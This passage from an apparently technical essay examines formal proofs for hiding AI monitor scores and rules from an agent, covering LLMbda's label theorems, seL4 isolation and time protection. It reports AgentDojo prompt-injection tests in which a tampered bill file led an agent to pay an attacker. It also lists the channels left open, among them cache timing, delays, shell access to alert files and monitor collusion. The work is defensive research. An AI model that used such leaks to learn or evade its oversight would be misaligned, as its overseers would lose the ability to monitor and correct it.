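The skipping version therefore supplies the ω that the theorem needs.

### Endorsing data without exposing secrets

LLMbda's "endorse" construct changes only the integrity half of a label, so endorsing a secret password gives a trusted password that is still secret. It also has no effect inside a branch selected by untrusted data, so if an attacker's text decides whether the program reaches an endorsement, the result is still untrusted.

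A second theorem covers programs that endorse. It shows that secrets stay protected from an observer who may see every public value, trusted or not, no matter what the attacker writes or the program endorses. The company's collector could therefore endorse the agent's commands without weakening the secrecy of the scores.

The same theorem covers declassification if the two halves of the label are swapped, but then it protects integrity instead of secrecy. The company's policy needs both kinds of exception, and neither form of the theorem covers both, so it would still need a separate limit on what the company's blocks reveal.

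Garby and colleagues also describe a safer endorsement that accepts only values from a fixed list. It endorses a copy of the value first and releases that copy only if it is on the list. Checking the list before endorsing fails because the check reads untrusted data, which makes the endorsement inside the branch useless. With n items on the list, an attacker can choose at most log₂ n bits of trusted data each time, though Garby and colleagues leave the formal proof of that limit to future work.

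### The interpreter is the harness

In LLMbda, a theorem covers the Lean program that runs the agent and calls the model. Many proofs about programming languages instead cover a language's formal rules, while a separate program runs the code. Garby and colleagues believe LLMbda is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about its own executable code.

The theorem has to deal with the fact that a call to a model isn't a mathematical function. The interpreter therefore takes an oracle as an input. An oracle works like a book of prepared answers, in which o(i, c) is the reply to the program's request number i after conversation c. With a fixed book, the interpreter always produces the same result. If someone draws the book at random using the model's probabilities, then

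P(the program's result is V) = P(the interpreter returns V with a random book).

The left side comes from the rules that the noninterference theorem covers, and the right side describes what the interpreter does.

In a live run, the oracle sends the conversation to the model's provider over the internet. The theorem assumes that the reply depends only on the conversation and fresh randomness. A provider that batches the agent's requests with the monitor's can break this assumption. The proof also doesn't cover the network code, the compiler that turns Lean into machine code, or the operating system.

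### Two successful attacks out of 1,296

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda to check that these rules still allow useful work. Randori first practises on invented data, where errors can't reveal or bring in anything from the real accounts, then writes a final plan before it reads any real data. They tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine prompt-injection attacks, three repetitions and three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. They also reran CaMeL, though some of its attacked runs didn't finish.

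| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
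| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

With only 16 tasks, the percentages without attacks have margins of error of about 20 points or more, so the differences between Randori and unchecked CaMeL mean little. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with its checks on is larger, but part of it comes from looser policies, since Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules and allows its plans to endorse data. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate fell to 62.5% with Qwen and 54.2% with MiMo.

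The test was also easier for the labels than the headline security figure suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call, so planning in advance was enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 of Randori's runs, including both successful attacks.

In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Randori's plan endorsed the file's contents, as the task required, and then paid the attacker. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that endorsement can't expose secrets. Endorsement lets untrusted data influence trusted actions. Without endorsement, the labels blocked this attack, but Randori couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file either.

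### Oversight data in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda against prompt injection, and their tests don't measure whether it can hide a monitor's findings from an agent. The theorem about secrecy carries over, though, if the company labels its oversight data S. Two functions would do most of the work:

```
let judge = \record. fork (
  let _ = clear in
  @((["S"]:rules) + (endorse [] record)))

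let tell_agent = \message.
  let _ = assert ["U"] message in
  @message
```

The @ sign sends a prompt and returns the reply. The first function endorses a record of the agent's action and sends it to the monitor model with the secret rules. Because the prompt is secret, the monitor's score is secret too. The fork then restores the agent's conversation exactly as it was.

The second function is the only one that should add text to the agent's conversation. Its "assert" stops the program unless the message is public. LLMbda doesn't require this check. Without it, a program can send a score to the agent, and the conversation then becomes secret. That is too late for oversight data, because the agent has already received the score.

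If the harness uses these functions everywhere, the theorem covers the agent's whole conversation, since the final conversation is part of a program's result. Changing the score then doesn't change the probability of any conversation, except for runs that don't finish. The monitor can end a run without a special release, because the theorem allows secrets to affect whether a program finishes. A refusal message based on the score does need a release, because the interpreter stops any program whose decision to send a prompt depends on a secret.

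Code that the agent writes can refer to functions in LLMbda's standard library, so the company has to keep rules and scores out of that library. The larger gap is that the coding agent's shell commands run real software in the container, outside the interpreter. Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are part of the program, and their banking tools are functions written in LLMbda. If a shell command reads a stray alert file and the harness labels the output public, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect the file's contents, because the label is wrong.

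### The seL4 kernel

An operating-system kernel can separate the agent from the oversight data even if it wasn't designed for agents. seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that controls memory, processor time and communication and leaves other services to ordinary programs. In 2013, Murray and colleagues proved that its 8,830 lines of C code enforce an information-flow policy between partitions, which are groups of programs with their own memory. A partition can run a full copy of Linux.

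The company could put the agent, its harness and its container in one partition, and the collector, monitor model and alert store in another. The policy would let information flow from the agent's partition to the monitor's but not back. A third partition could hold the stop control, which would be the only way for the monitor to influence the agent.

The property is nonleakage, a relative of channel control. If two states agree on the contents of a partition p, on the scheduler, and on every partition that may send information to p during the next n steps, then p's contents must still be the same in both after those n steps. The existence of other partitions and when they run need not be secret, because seL4 follows a fixed timetable. This suits oversight data, since the agent would learn that something else uses the processor but would not learn the oversight results.

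Murray and colleagues assume that all programs in the partitions are malicious and work together. This assumption covers a monitor model that colludes with the agent through stored data, but not through timing.

This proof also uses unwinding. After each step, a partition's contents may depend only on its own earlier contents, the scheduler, and the partition that was running, if the policy lets that partition send to it. One of the hardest parts was showing that sending a one-way message reveals nothing to the sender about the receiver's state.

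Murray and colleagues carried out the proof on a simpler specification of the kernel. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows. Ordinary refinement can introduce leaks, so they first removed from the specification every choice that a program could observe. This change took 23 of the about 51 person-months spent on the information-flow work. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that connects the C code to the machine code the processor runs.

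The work also exposed channels that surprised longtime seL4 users. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a partition that gave up its permission could learn whether another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring each shared permission to have a spare copy that nobody can delete.

### Conditions on the kernel proof

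The proof applies only to a system with a particular configuration:

- Whoever sets up the partitions has to grant permissions that match the policy.
- Devices can't write directly to memory.
- Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so programs have to keep checking whether a device has new data.
- Communication routes between partitions can't disappear during a run.
- The machine uses a single processor core.

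These conditions are common in high-security systems but awkward for a company running AI agents. A graphics processor normally reads and writes memory directly, so the models would probably have to run on another server, which would need its own separation. Slides from the seL4 project in 2024 listed 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and the proofs covered only single-core systems.

The 2013 proof also depends on some components being correct, including the C compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. The later machine-code proof removes much of the need to trust the compiler.

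Most importantly for the company, the seL4 proof does not cover timing channels. A partition could fill a shared cache and slow down the next partition. It could also delay that partition's start by making a system call just before its own turn ended. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the seL4 verification "has no concept of time" and so can't support any claim about timing channels.

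### Time protection

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should separate programs in time as well as in memory, and tested a version of seL4 that does so. The kernel clears the processor core's caches and similar state before another partition runs. It gives each partition its own section of the larger shared caches. It also makes every switch between partitions last as long as the slowest possible one, so that a partition cannot learn anything from the length of a switch.

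Common Arm and x86 processors couldn't clear all of this hidden state. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) therefore added an instruction, fence.t, to an open RISC-V processor. The instruction clears the vulnerable state and makes the switching time independent of what ran before.

Nobody can write an exact list of the memory accesses a processor will make, because manufacturers keep the freedom to reorder them. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* by recording a set of "touched addresses", which includes every address the kernel might access. Their proof then covers all possible orders of access within that set.

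They proved that no secrets from other partitions remain in the cache state that the running partition can observe, provided the kernel and hardware meet certain conditions. The kernel must touch only the current partition's memory and switch between partitions correctly, and its other information-flow properties must hold. The hardware must clear, divide and delay as required. As of 2023, they had not proved that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions, and they had made little progress on the proofs connecting the specification to the C code.

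In one measured channel, a program tries to signal by either making a system call or doing nothing. The channel's capacity was 0.0096 bits per observation when the two partitions shared a copy of the kernel and 0.0001 bits when they had separate copies, which is no more than sampling error would produce.

During the formal work, Buckley and colleagues found a mistake that measurements could have missed. An earlier design loaded shared kernel data into the cache before each switch, on the assumption that this always left the cache in the same state. It doesn't, because processors choose which old data to replace in ways that manufacturers rarely document.

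The 2023 theorem requires complete isolation, but the company needs a route from the agent to the monitor. That route can also leak information from the monitor back to the agent. When the agent's partition sends a notification, the kernel writes to the monitor's memory, and the time this takes depends on what the monitor has been doing. Making every notification take the same amount of time isn't enough, because the write also leaves traces in the core's caches.

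The proof for seL4 was unfinished in September 2026, when the seL4 Summit (2026) programme described the verification efforts as "ongoing". *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported a new approach to extending the proof to the C code, and an implementation of one-way communication designed to have no timing leak in either direction. Proving that this communication is secure remained a next step. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addressed the intermediate problem of showing that the C code stays within the same addresses as an earlier version of the kernel written in Haskell.

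Even a finished proof of time protection won't cover delays that a program's own logic causes. Buckley and colleagues exclude these delays because the kernel can't be responsible for them. For example, if the harness waits for the monitor model before returning a result, time protection does nothing about that delay.

### Comparing the proofs

| Layer | What researchers have proved | What has to be true | Channels left open |
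|---|---|---|---|
| Harness: LLMbda's interpreter | Hidden data affect visible results only through runs that don't finish, apart from endorsed data | Labels are correct; each reply depends only on the conversation and chance; Lean, the network code and the computer work correctly | Timing, tools outside the program, shared model servers, training |
| Kernel: seL4 | One partition can influence another's stored data only by permitted routes | The configuration meets the conditions; the unverified assembly, start-up code and hardware are correct | Caches, late system calls, external devices |
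| Kernel with time protection | If the kernel meets certain conditions, cache state reveals no other partition's secrets | seL4 meets those conditions; the hardware obeys its contract; one core; no permitted communication | Delays in programs, memory controllers, power use and heat |
| Hardware: RISC-V core with fence.t | No proof that the processor obeys the contract; tests found the measured channels closed | The tests covered every important channel | Any hidden state that the tests missed |

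The trusted computing bases differ greatly. If the company runs LLMbda's interpreter on ordinary Linux, it must trust the whole Linux kernel. An agent that gains administrator rights could read the interpreter's memory, and a theorem about labels would not prevent this. With seL4 beneath two partitions, the agent could take over its own copy of Linux and still have no access to the alert store. Keeping the stored data separate would then depend on seL4 and its configuration, not the harness.

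Proofs about a kernel and proofs about a program running on it don't automatically combine. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a "long-unbridged" gap between the proofs about seL4 and the facts about its system calls needed to verify a program that uses them. The company could therefore run a verified harness on a verified kernel without having a single theorem that covers both.

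If the company could choose only one, the kernel would be better for keeping scores away from the agent. The harness proof matters more when one program has to handle both oversight data and the agent's prompts, but the company can usually avoid that design.

### The unverified model

One objection is that a proof about the software around a large language model misses the main danger, because nobody can verify the model itself.

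LLMbda's theorem holds for any reply probabilities, including those of a model trying to discover its score. Murray and colleagues go further and assume that every program in every partition is hostile. Neither proof depends on predicting what the agent will do, because each limits the information that reaches it. A more capable model might make better use of a leak that the proofs don't cover, such as a delay, but it can't infer a score from text that is equally likely for every score.

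The objection is right wherever the company depends on a model's judgement. In Randori's two failures, the labels worked as designed, but a model had written a plan that treated a dangerous file as safe. Likewise, the theorem can guarantee that the monitor's rules stay secret, but not that the monitor will notice that the agent opened the credentials file.
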